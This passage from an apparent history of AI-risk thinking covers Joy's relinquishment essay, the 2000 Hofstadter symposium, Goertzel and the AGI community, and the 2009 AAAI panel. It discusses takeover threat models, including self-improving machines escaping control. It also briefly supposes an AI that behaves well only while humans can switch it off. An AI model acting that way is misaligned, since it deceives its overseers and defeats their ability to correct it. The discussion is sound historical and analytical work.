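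At the University of California, Berkeley, Joy led the design of a version of the Unix operating system that became standard in universities, and in 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems. He was not a transhumanist, but he took much of his picture of the future from Kurzweil and Moravec. Dixon (2000) wrote in *Manifest Technology*, an article for a New Jersey newspaper, that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* inspired Joy's thinking.

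Joy expected electronics made from single molecules to keep up with Moore's law for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which requires power to double about every 18 months. He drew on Moravec's *Robot* to describe a future in which robots take over people's work. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski argued that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that they could no longer switch them off. Joy had found the passage in Kurzweil's book.

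Joy expected the same advances as the optimists but did not welcome them. His essay covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, so few groups can do it. Joy thought that small groups, or even individuals, could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, and he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

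Joy thought self-replication would make the damage much worse. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can spread from person to person. If Drexler's assemblers escaped control, they might copy themselves until they had destroyed all life, an accident known as the "gray goo" problem. Joy also considered it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

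The essay's argument about replication works best for germs, which already copy themselves. Nobody had built an assembler in 2000, and a robot would need metal, chips and factories to reproduce. An intelligent program would be much easier to copy, but somebody would have to write one first, and the argument doesn't show that anybody could.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement to give up some kinds of research and development. His model was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, though he regretted that they had started about 15 years too late. Timing matters to his case because ideas, unlike uranium, can spread freely once someone has them. He also warned that an arms race would be very hard to end once it began. Dixon found little practical advice in the essay beyond this.

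### Hofstadter's panel

Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the symposium, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded the announcement to a mailing list three days before the event, in a message titled *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000).

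The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland of the University of Michigan. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by testing many variants and recombining the best. The panel also included Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist; John Koza, who had adapted Holland's method to evolve whole programs; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; and Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations.

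The sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy, its Symbolic Systems Program, its Center for the Study of Language and Information and the business school's futurist club. In the announcement, Hofstadter called the forecasts "surrealistic" but insisted that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books "are not the works of crackpots". He based this on their reviews in leading publications, which were often very favourable. Good reviews may be a reason to consider a book's claims, but a newspaper reviewer cannot check a forecast for 2100. The announcement also wrongly credited Moravec with founding Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, when he had only joined it.

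Hofstadter told the audience that he had been selective about whom he invited, but attendees remembered the details differently. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, says he admitted that the panel had no "serious naysayers". In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a report for the Extropians' mailing list, Mike Linksvayer wrote that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. Another subscriber thought he had left out all opponents of technology except Joy. Linksvayer's version seems the most likely, because Joy opposed certain technologies and still got one of the main speaking slots.

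A more excitable account, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), comes from the Ceptual Institute, a website for speculative essays about systems and consciousness. It puts the crowd at 700 to 800 and says that Hofstadter wanted to know who "we" would be in 2093, rather than to debate whether AI could be conscious.

In 2000, Hofstadter was more curious and worried than convinced. According to notes by Craig Kaplan in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he was impressed by David Cope's music-composing program, whose work listeners had mistaken for a human composer's. He had made the program a main subject of a Stanford University symposium in 1997. He also described two ways the planet might be ruined. In the "High IQ" scenario, intelligent machines take over and perhaps eliminate humanity. In the "Low IQ" scenario, mindless replicators turn everything into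 goo.

He did not say which he thought more likely, at least in Kaplan's notes. When the *Ceptual Institute* writer asked him afterwards whether he had heard anything new that would contribute to the broad theory of mind and nature he was looking for, he said no. He later wrote a chapter called "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" for *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005). Much later, the speed of AI progress terrified him, according to a forum post titled *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk*.

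### Whether faster computers would be enough

Kurzweil based his argument, as usual, on exponential growth in hardware and the reverse engineering of the brain. According to Kaplan's notes, he predicted that by 2050 $1,000 would buy at least as much computing power as all the human brains on earth.

Holland replied that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". He expected intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. He gave the example of the board game Go, where adding rows and columns increases the number of positions so quickly that it cancels out the gains from faster computers.

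The arithmetic supports him. Each point on a Go board can be empty, black or white. Enlarging the standard board from 19 by 19 lines to 20 by 20 adds 39 points, which multiplies the possible arrangements by 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18. To examine every arrangement in the same time as before, a computer would need about 62 doublings in speed, which would take 93 years at one doubling every 18 months.

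But a good program does not examine every arrangement. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 after learning which moves were worth considering. Either side could cite that result as support, since it required both new methods and much faster machines.

Holland also objected that predictions 30 years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. He argued that physicists had spent five decades and billions of dollars on fusion power without getting very far because their theory was not good enough, and that the theory of intelligence was far poorer. He knew the difficulty from his own field, where someone who wants to evolve an intelligent program has to decide what counts as success and what environment to train it in, and often nobody knows.

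"Always" is too strong, because Moore's law is an observed trend with no deep theory behind it, and it had held for about 35 years by then. But Moore's law describes computer chips, and Kurzweil had no comparable record of progress in intelligence. Holland's objection applies fully to predicting progress in intelligence from progress in chips.

Kurzweil indicated that something like Moore's law applied to software too. Linksvayer waited eagerly for the reasons, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland also asked Joy how far operating systems had advanced in 30 years, and Joy answered that their function was fixed. A *Wired* report, which Damien Broderick quoted in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, adds that Joy said their size seemed to follow Moore's law, to howls from the crowd. Joy's joke about his own industry helped Holland, because it implied that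 programs had grown enormously without doing much more.

Koza measured the computing that evolution would need in what he called "brain-seconds". He estimated that the brain has about 10^12 connections, each of which handles a signal in about a millisecond, so one brain-second is about 10^15 operations. His evolved programs had begun to match human work, such as patented circuit designs, when he could use between one and three brain-seconds of computing on a problem.

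He concluded that evolving a whole mind would take vastly more computing power. Simulating a single brain for 20 years would use about 600 million brain-seconds, and an evolutionary search would have to test many brains. Kurzweil replied that once a program has learned something, anyone can copy it. The enormous computation would therefore not have to be repeated, though it would still have to be done the first time.

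An audience member asked whether a mind designed with the knowledge of 2100 could run on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec seemed to think that those computers lacked the storage or the speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but wondered why the mind couldn't just run very slowly. On the mailing list, another subscriber objected that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless. Yudkowsky disagreed in a reply, also titled *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, arguing that such an AI could still rewrite its own code and would run faster on the next year's hardware. If Yudkowsky was right, what was missing in 2000 was mainly the design, as Holland thought, though the two had very different hopes for what would follow.

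### Restraint or defence

Joy told the audience that he feared the new technologies because he believed in them. According to Slashdot, he borrowed a Roman idea that rigidly applying even a just law can produce the greatest injustice, and argued that scientists should usually be free to publish their findings, but not if publication leads to the "democratization of evil". The Slashdot writer found this extremely compelling but could not tell what form the restraint should take. Linksvayer recalled Joy vaguely suggesting arms control treaties with inspections and strict liability for companies that cause harm. He also believed that Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, though nobody recorded how Joy arrived at that figure.

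Moravec's talk is the best documented, because organism.earth has a transcript. He answered Joy with an analogy to immune systems. The first living things evolved defences only after other organisms began to eat them. He argued that societies work the same way. The recipe for dynamite spreads through books, and people like Kaczynski do terrible things with explosives, but society develops ways to deal with them.

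Moravec expected the same with engineered diseases, which he thought would most likely come from a well-funded military laboratory. He said there might be "considerable damage", but that perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work on a cure as had worked on the disease. He added that people could escape biological threats altogether by moving their minds into machines.

The analogy is less comforting than he made it sound. Immune systems evolved because a great many organisms without them died. A thousand-to-one advantage in researchers helps a lot if a disease takes years to spread, but much less if it takes weeks. Uploading also doesn't help anyone who catches the disease before uploading exists.

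Moravec had a stronger reply to relinquishment itself. Joy had said that the new technologies need no special materials and that people could develop them on a small scale. Moravec accepted this and concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", since inspectors would have nothing to look for. Companies would also keep developing them, because even a slightly better process lets one firm grow at another's expense.

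This is a serious difficulty for Joy, whose models were arms control agreements, because inspectors can look for uranium much more easily than for an idea. Joy might have answered that people could at least slow the research before the dangerous discoveries, leaving more time for the defences Moravec was counting on.

Kaplan's notes make Moravec sound more cautious than he was. In them, he urges people to discuss the dangers and work together to avoid them. In the transcript, he says that people will have to sort through their options partly by a "trial and error process". Trial and error is hard to apply to a technology that might kill everyone on the first error. According to Kaplan's notes, Holland saw this problem. He compared the new dangers to those of the Manhattan Project, wanted bodies to regulate and discuss them, and said the main thing was to avoid unrecoverable mistakes.

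### Merkle and Joy

According to Kaplan, Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment: people who stop doing research no longer know what they are talking about, hostile groups will get the technology anyway, and technology saves lives. He wanted researchers to find out first whether nanotechnology favours attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles once did.

He proposed a technical safeguard against accidents, called the "broadcast architecture". Tiny machines would receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying a full set themselves, so a stray machine could not go on copying itself. Linksvayer doubted that this was safe, because anyone who found a flaw in the machines' security could broadcast harmful instructions to them.

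Joy then asked Merkle a question, but the eyewitnesses disagree about what it was. According to the Slashdot account, Joy asked whether biological weapons favour attack or defence, and Merkle "embarrassingly" answered "I'm not sure." According to the Ceptual Institute account, Joy asked about nanotechnology and Merkle avoided answering.

The difference affects who won the exchange. Biological weapons already existed, so one might reasonably expect someone who called for weighing attack against defence to have an opinion about them. But nobody could yet know the answer for nanotechnology, which was Merkle's argument for studying it. The *Ceptual Institute* account is openly sympathetic to Joy and portrays Merkle as a salesman for industry, so it is weak evidence against him.

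A Slashdot reader who had been in the hall defended Merkle and recalled that Joy asked the audience whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. About half raised their hands for attack and about a third for defence. Merkle then asked who thought more study was needed to find out, and more than two thirds raised their hands.

If these fractions are roughly right, and few people voted for both attack and defence, at least half of the audience gave an answer and then agreed that nobody had studied the question enough. The fractions come from one partisan's memory of a rough count. The audience was also hardly neutral, since the director of the Foresight Institute, where Merkle was a leading figure, had sent the announcement to the institute's friends and urged them to arrive early.

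Kelly mostly stayed out of this quarrel and answered the question in the symposium's title. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on The Technium, he wrote that new species rarely replace old ones because finding an unoccupied niche is easier. He expected machines to do mainly the work people didn't want, and to have many kinds of minds, as different from ours as a calculator's arithmetic is from a person's. He liked Moravec's idea that robots are our children, but concluded from it that we have a duty to give them good values before letting them go.

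His ecological argument does not fully support its conclusion. He acknowledged that most extinctions result from causes such as a changing climate, not from a rival taking the species' place, so humans could die out even if no machine competed for theirs.

Kurzweil seems to have shifted his position slightly by the end. He read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up developing all hardware and software in case it harmed the world. According to the *Ceptual Institute* writer, Kurzweil conceded within the half hour that complete, unrestrained development was probably naive. Linksvayer doesn't mention this concession.

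### The symposium as evidence of peer opinion

The symposium shows that by 2000 a major university would host a serious debate among established scientists about Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, though hosting it did not mean endorsing them. The participants' agreement that machines could in principle be intelligent proves almost nothing, because Hofstadter had chosen people who already thought so. Their disagreements about dates and danger are more informative, because he had not selected them for their views on either. Holland and Koza, who had spent their careers on computers that learn by evolution, both thought the optimists underestimated how hard it would be to produce a mind. The participants divided differently over danger, and Linksvayer counted Koza on Joy's side and Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil against them.

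Eight speakers are a small sample, and an anonymous reader complained on Slashdot that Hofstadter should have invited people in neural networks, machine learning and robotics who had built their careers around making intelligent machines. This was unfair to Moravec, but most of the panel did work in other fields. The Foresight Institute called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, but its praise is worth little because one of the panelists was affiliated with the institute.

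The eyewitnesses also disagree about how the audience received Joy. In another message titled *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Jeff Davis told the Extropians that people forgot Joy's gloomy message as soon as he finished, in favour of more stories about wonderful technology. The *Ceptual Institute* writer saw a crowd surround Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards. Both accounts could be true, given the size of the audience. Linksvayer thought Joy was scaremongering to make himself famous, but he also considered many of the concerns valid and found Merkle at least as irritating. He also heard speakers suggest that consciousness is a pattern that could run on any material. He wrote that this was ordinary daydreaming for Extropians, but "somehow it's pleasant to hear it in public."

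John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, were not on the panel but answered Joy on 13 April with a different complaint. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of "technological tunnel vision". In the 1950s, they wrote, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists had expected apocalypse. Both overlooked the protesters, regulators and treaties that would greatly slow nuclear power. Consumers had just shown similar resistance to genetic engineering by boycotting modified food.

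They also thought Joy treated very large steps as small ones, as if counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Merkle and Drexler, who had worked with them at Xerox, had run simulations of molecular machines, but nobody had explained how to get from the simulations to a working device. They judged that computer science in 2000 was about as far as ever from a robot with the common sense of a five-year-old, but Joy was worried about the machines of 2030.

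The nuclear example supports Joy's argument more than Brown and Duguid intended. Protesters and regulators restrained nuclear power, and Joy was asking for restraint, although a power station is much easier to find than a laboratory that edits genes. Brown and Duguid half conceded this at the end. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose predictions of disaster they thought had failed partly because the warnings prompted people to act.

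## Ben Goertzel and the artificial general intelligence community

Ben Goertzel was already trying to build a thinking machine at Webmind, the New York company he ran, when John Holland told the Stanford audience in April 2000 that the theory of intelligence was too poor to support predictions. Webmind collapsed in 2001, and Goertzel spent the next decade bringing together researchers who shared his ambition. He called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several leading AI companies now say it is their aim.

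Goertzel started university at 15 and began research on AI a year later. He told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because the computer science departments of the 1980s mostly wanted "narrow AI", programs that do one kind of task. He taught at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before he moved into software.

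### Who coined "AGI"

Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of proposals for machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) admits he didn't love the term but thought it better than the alternatives.

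Goertzel disliked Kurzweil's term "strong AI" because it implies that all other AI is weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess program like Deep Blue. Philosophers had also been using the term for the claim that a suitable program would really have a mind, which Searle had attacked with the Chinese Room argument.

Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud used it for systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military job.

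Gubrud wrote about war, and argued that people had limited the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting in senseless wars. Machines that could do all their work would remove that limit. If weapons factories could also copy themselves, a country would fall behind by roughly a factor of two for every generation of factories it missed. After ten generations, its rival would have a thousandfold advantage. Gubrud thought a generation might take as little as 15 minutes with molecular machinery, so the rival could gain that advantage in two and a half hours.

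He prepared the paper, which contains the earliest known use of the phrase, for a Foresight Institute conference on nanotechnology. He cited two of the pioneers, Moravec on the growth of computing power and Vinge on the singularity, but he used the phrase to call for arms control.

Other people have received or claimed credit for the term. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) repeats the AI developer Peter Voss's account that he, Goertzel and Legg chose it together. nLab's *Ben Goertzel* (2023) says that Goertzel coined it in print, which Goertzel's own account contradicts. Voss could be right if he was one of the friends Goertzel emailed.

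These are recollections from years later, and some details conflict. For example, Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates it to 2007. But it seems clear that Gubrud was the first person known to use the term, that Legg proposed it again with no sign that he had seen Gubrud's paper, and that Goertzel spread it.

### The conferences

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his community-building was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main aim was human immortality. Goertzel convinced him that a good way to achieve it was to build AGI systems that would solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried to raise money from investors, had little success, and decided that they should first make AGI better known.

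They held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and Klein paid most of the costs. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event.

Transhumanist hopes helped create the AGI conferences, but many of the researchers who came had learned their methods elsewhere. Paul Rosenbloom had worked on Soar, a long-running attempt to model human problem solving. Selmer Bringsjord used formal logic, as John McCarthy had. Marcus Hutter built on the work of Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who had attended the Dartmouth workshop. Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about methods because he thought earlier discussions of "human-level AI" had tied the goal too closely to particular approaches.

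Goertzel said the 2006 workshop made him realise that many AI researchers had secret AGI projects and feared for their reputations. He had recruited the participants from his own small network, so they can't show how common this was in the field. The subject was also not completely taboo, since Goertzel (2007) mentioned in a talk published in early 2007 that mainstream AI conferences had held several workshops on "human level intelligence" in the previous few years.

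### OpenCog

Goertzel's best-known design is OpenCog, an open-source project he started in 2008 with software from his company Novamente. OpenCog stores knowledge in a single network, where nodes represent things such as concepts and links represent relations between them. A link can carry one number for how probable the relation is and another for how much evidence supports it. Several programs work on this network at the same time.

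One program reasons with probabilities. Suppose 80 per cent of the pets on a street are dogs, and 90 per cent of dogs chase balls. To estimate how many pets on the street chase balls, the program also needs the share of other pets that do. If 20 per cent of all pets are dogs and 30 per cent of all pets chase balls, then ball-chasing dogs make up 18 per cent of all pets, and other ball-chasing pets make up the remaining 12 per cent. Since 80 per cent of all pets are not dogs, 15 per cent of those chase balls. The estimate for the street is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 75 per cent. This assumes that dogs and other pets on the street chase balls at the same rates as those elsewhere.

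Another program evolves small pieces of software using a method related to Koza's. A third manages attention by raising the importance of recently useful items and letting the importance of others decay, so that the system doesn't waste time on irrelevant facts.

Goertzel expected these parts to help one another when they got stuck, which he called "cognitive synergy". A reasoning program can quickly face too many possible next steps, and the attention program can select which ones to try. The evolved programs can find patterns and add them to the network for the reasoning program to use. Reasoning can also help identify which new programs are worth testing.

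Goertzel and his colleagues published papers and books on the components. They also built virtual dogs for the online world Second Life that learned simple tricks from a human teacher's examples and praise. The research produced working code that others could inspect, but a virtual dog learning to fetch is weak evidence that combining the same components would produce general intelligence.

It is also hard to tell how close such a system is to human-level intelligence. In a survey of AGI designs, Goertzel (2014) concluded that it would be fairly easy to recognise a finished human-level machine, such as a robot that graduates from a university, but that measuring partial progress was much more problematic. A team could therefore work on OpenCog for years without an agreed way to tell how far it had got.

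### A transhumanist against the Extropians

Goertzel was open about his transhumanism. By 2010 he chaired Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association, and that year he published *A Cosmist Manifesto*, in which he looked forward to people merging with technology, uploading their minds and spreading to the stars. He wrote that he personally wanted to become "a transhuman superbeing". De Garis's Cosmists had accepted the risk of human extinction, but Goertzel wanted ordinary humanity to continue for anyone who preferred it.

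In *The Extropian Creed*, written in September 2000, Goertzel disagreed with other transhumanists about people who might be left behind. He quoted Moravec, who had told Mark Dery in 1993 that the social and economic effects of robots were "largely irrelevant" because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel found this disturbing and hard to reconcile with Max More's claim that an enhanced human would be benevolent.

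His other main example was his friend Sasha Chislenko, an Extropian who designed software that recommends things to people based on others' ratings. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Yet Chislenko was generous in person and gave his ideas away online.

In the mid-1990s Goertzel had suggested on the Extropians' mailing list that compassion might be a universal value. Subscribers replied with some abuse and some arguments in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their previous subject. He chose not to pay for the list after the free 30 days. In the essay he concluded that it was fortunate the Extropians had so little power and called for "a humanist transhumanism" instead.

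Some of the essay is unfair. Goertzel bases his speculation about why people become Extropians largely on one friend, though he warns against overgeneralising. He also names Minsky and Kurzweil as figures behind the movement, although Minsky had only spoken at its conferences and Kurzweil had not yet spoken at one. But Goertzel shared most of the Extropians' technical hopes, so his objections are good evidence that people could hold those hopes without accepting libertarian politics.

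### The "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to build a "seed AI", a program of modest intelligence that would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. In 2008 it helped pay for the start of OpenCog, and Goertzel took the title of the institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel became an adviser.

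By October 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute were leaving comments on Goertzel's blog saying they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010) replied in a long post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction.

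He could not find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard. In his reconstruction, very few of all possible minds would care about people, so a mind picked at random would probably not. Giving a machine roughly human values might not be enough, because human values are complex and fragile, and the machine's values could quickly drift until it had no respect for ours. Once a machine became intelligent enough, it would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Unless its builders had proved that it would stay friendly, the result would probably be a superhuman machine that had no reason to keep humans around.

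Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other beings. He was much less convinced by the rest. He considered human values robust because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He also thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual.

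His point about values is weak because all of those historical changes happened in human brains. They are little evidence of what would happen to a rough copy of human values in a machine. The disagreement about speed matters more, since his alternative plan depends on it.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. The researchers would use these experiments to develop a theory of machine ethics. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. The experiments might give useful warnings if AI progresses gradually, but a sudden advance could make one of them disastrous.

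Even if progress were slow, a machine that behaves well while people can switch it off might behave differently once they can't. Goertzel also weakened the last step himself when he wrote later in the post that humanity "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress", in which case pausing is hardly an option.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine would depend on a theory of physics that might change, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any system efficient enough to build would be partly unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power.

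These are good objections to the institute's solution, but they do not make AGI less dangerous. If AGI without a proof is deadly and a proof is impossible, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build it.

Goertzel complained that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. This is true, but a risk of extinction does not have to be likely to matter. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a hard takeoff, and a 30 per cent chance that a hard takeoff would be fatal. The total risk is then 9 per cent, far below what the institute's supporters were claiming but still very high for an accident that kills everyone. Goertzel gave no figures of his own. He pointed instead to the harm of delay, because people die every day from diseases that an AGI might help to cure.

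### Replies to Goertzel

Some who replied wanted better arguments from the institute. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, posted on LessWrong in November 2010, asks the institute to set out its reasoning mathematically, give its probabilities and explain where they came from. Readers also questioned Goertzel's statement that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all rejected the Scary Idea. Bostrom had warned against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones, but this does not show that he thought extinction was likely.

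The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the argument with Goertzel directly in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with their shared views. Both thought involuntary death is bad and technology could prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel even considered it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. He and the institute disagreed mainly about how probable this outcome was and what researchers should do in the meantime, and neither saw the other's transhumanism as the problem.

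In the 2013 interview, Goertzel advised Muehlhauser on turning the institute's concerns into an academic field. He thought researchers would never adopt the name "Friendly AI" and that the institute should welcome people who were not working on self-improving machines. He also asked whether a hidden group of people was worried about safety, like the secretive AGI researchers he had found in 2006. He thought the institute's task would be much harder without such a group.

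### From Legg to DeepMind

Legg took the idea of AGI into industry. He wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff's theory of prediction and then a doctoral thesis under Hutter, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and proposed a mathematical one of their own:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent whose intelligence the formula measures, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate the environment. The formula adds up the agent's results over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent gets a high score only if it does well in many different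 environments, which is what "general" means here.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The definition also gives no special weight to human concerns. But it is a precise account of general intelligence that does not depend on uploading, immortality or a date for the singularity.

Legg found early funding for his company through singularitarian circles. The Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Reason (2007) reported about 600 people at the second one in San Francisco. Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, both spoke at the 2010 Summit, where they met Peter Thiel, an investor who had given money to the institute. His firm Founders Fund became one of the first backers of DeepMind, which Legg and Hassabis founded in London that year with Mustafa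 Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014.

The link between a transhumanist network and DeepMind, a leading AI company, is well documented. The network gave DeepMind's founders an audience and an introduction to an investor at a time when, in a remark quoted on Wikipedia, talk of AGI "would put you on the lunatic fringe". DeepMind became known for combining neural networks with learning from rewards. University researchers had developed both, so the company's methods did not necessarily come from the network.

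Legg shared the institute's worries. He discussed them in an interview on LessWrong in 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### An old goal with a new name

The goal of general intelligence did not originate with transhumanism, despite the link to DeepMind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that McCarthy is generally credited with coining "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, dated 31 August 1955. The proposal's premise was that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". This goal was about as general as possible, and it came more than 30 years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Minsky co-wrote the proposal, but he published his arguments for replacing the brain decades later.

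Most AI researchers then turned to narrower problems, where they could show progress. Goertzel and his friends revived the older goal of building general intelligence, named it "artificial general intelligence" and organised meetings where people could discuss it without embarrassment. Transhumanists did much of this work and funded some of it.

Legg is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Wikipedia's *Ben Goertzel* lists Goertzel, at 59, as chief executive of SingularityNET, which he founded as an online market for AI services that no single company would control. He has also continued to develop OpenCog's approach, in which programs work on a shared network of explicit knowledge, whereas the best-known AI systems learn from huge amounts of text. Pei Wang, who ran the AGI community's journal, complains on the web page *Artificial General Intelligence* that many people now equate "AGI"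 with large language models and don't know that other approaches exist.

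## Established scientists who dismissed the singularity and those who changed their minds

In 2008, the year of the first full AGI conference, the main professional society of AI researchers set up a panel to consider futures like those Vinge and Kurzweil had described. Most of its members were sceptical. By September 2026, one of the panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that such an explosion might come soon and that governments should urgently prepare for it.

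### What the 2009 panel rejected

Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired its panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's website lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, and 19 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and Goertzel are not on the list. But AAAI's description of the panel's task mentions Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and includes questions about loss of human control.

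In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) treated Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

This summary by two chairs is good evidence of what prominent AI researchers thought in 2009, but it includes no vote and no dates. It also contains almost no argument, apart from a remark that AI scientists themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to expect superhuman machines late, but it has no bearing on whether they would be safe.

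The panel took some concerns seriously. Its members wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. They also discussed malicious software that might learn about its victims and act in secret. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is therefore unfair to the panel, which it uses as its example immediately after describing "AI Risk Deniers", who reject any concern about AI, even about existing systems. Yampolskiy also treats agreement among AI safety researchers as the scientific consensus and classes AI researchers who disagree as "wrong experts", which makes the consensus hard to dispute.

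Horvitz kept working on the subject. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traced that much longer project back to the panel.

### Machines that could see

Some researchers began to change their minds well before ChatGPT. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel's members had felt no great urgency. Warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently, though he cited no survey.

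His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs, assuming that something else would supply the perceptions. Once perception worked, they could connect it to everything they had already built.

Selman also saw some support for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". Researchers had worked out the core ideas of neural networks by the mid-1980s, but the networks did not work well until computers became several orders of magnitude more powerful. The household robots Moravec had predicted did not arrive with the hardware, and even neural networks supported his theory only in part, because they also needed far more data.

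Goertzel said in 2013 that researchers would never adopt the Singularity Institute's term "Friendly AI". But at about that time Selman used it in the slides, in the phrase "Friendly AI by design", and associated it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Selman still listed common sense as an open problem. For example, in the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam," a machine has to work out that "it" means the table. Language models now answer such questions easily, and they contributed much more to the changes of mind that followed in 2023.

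### Hofstadter's shrinking dates

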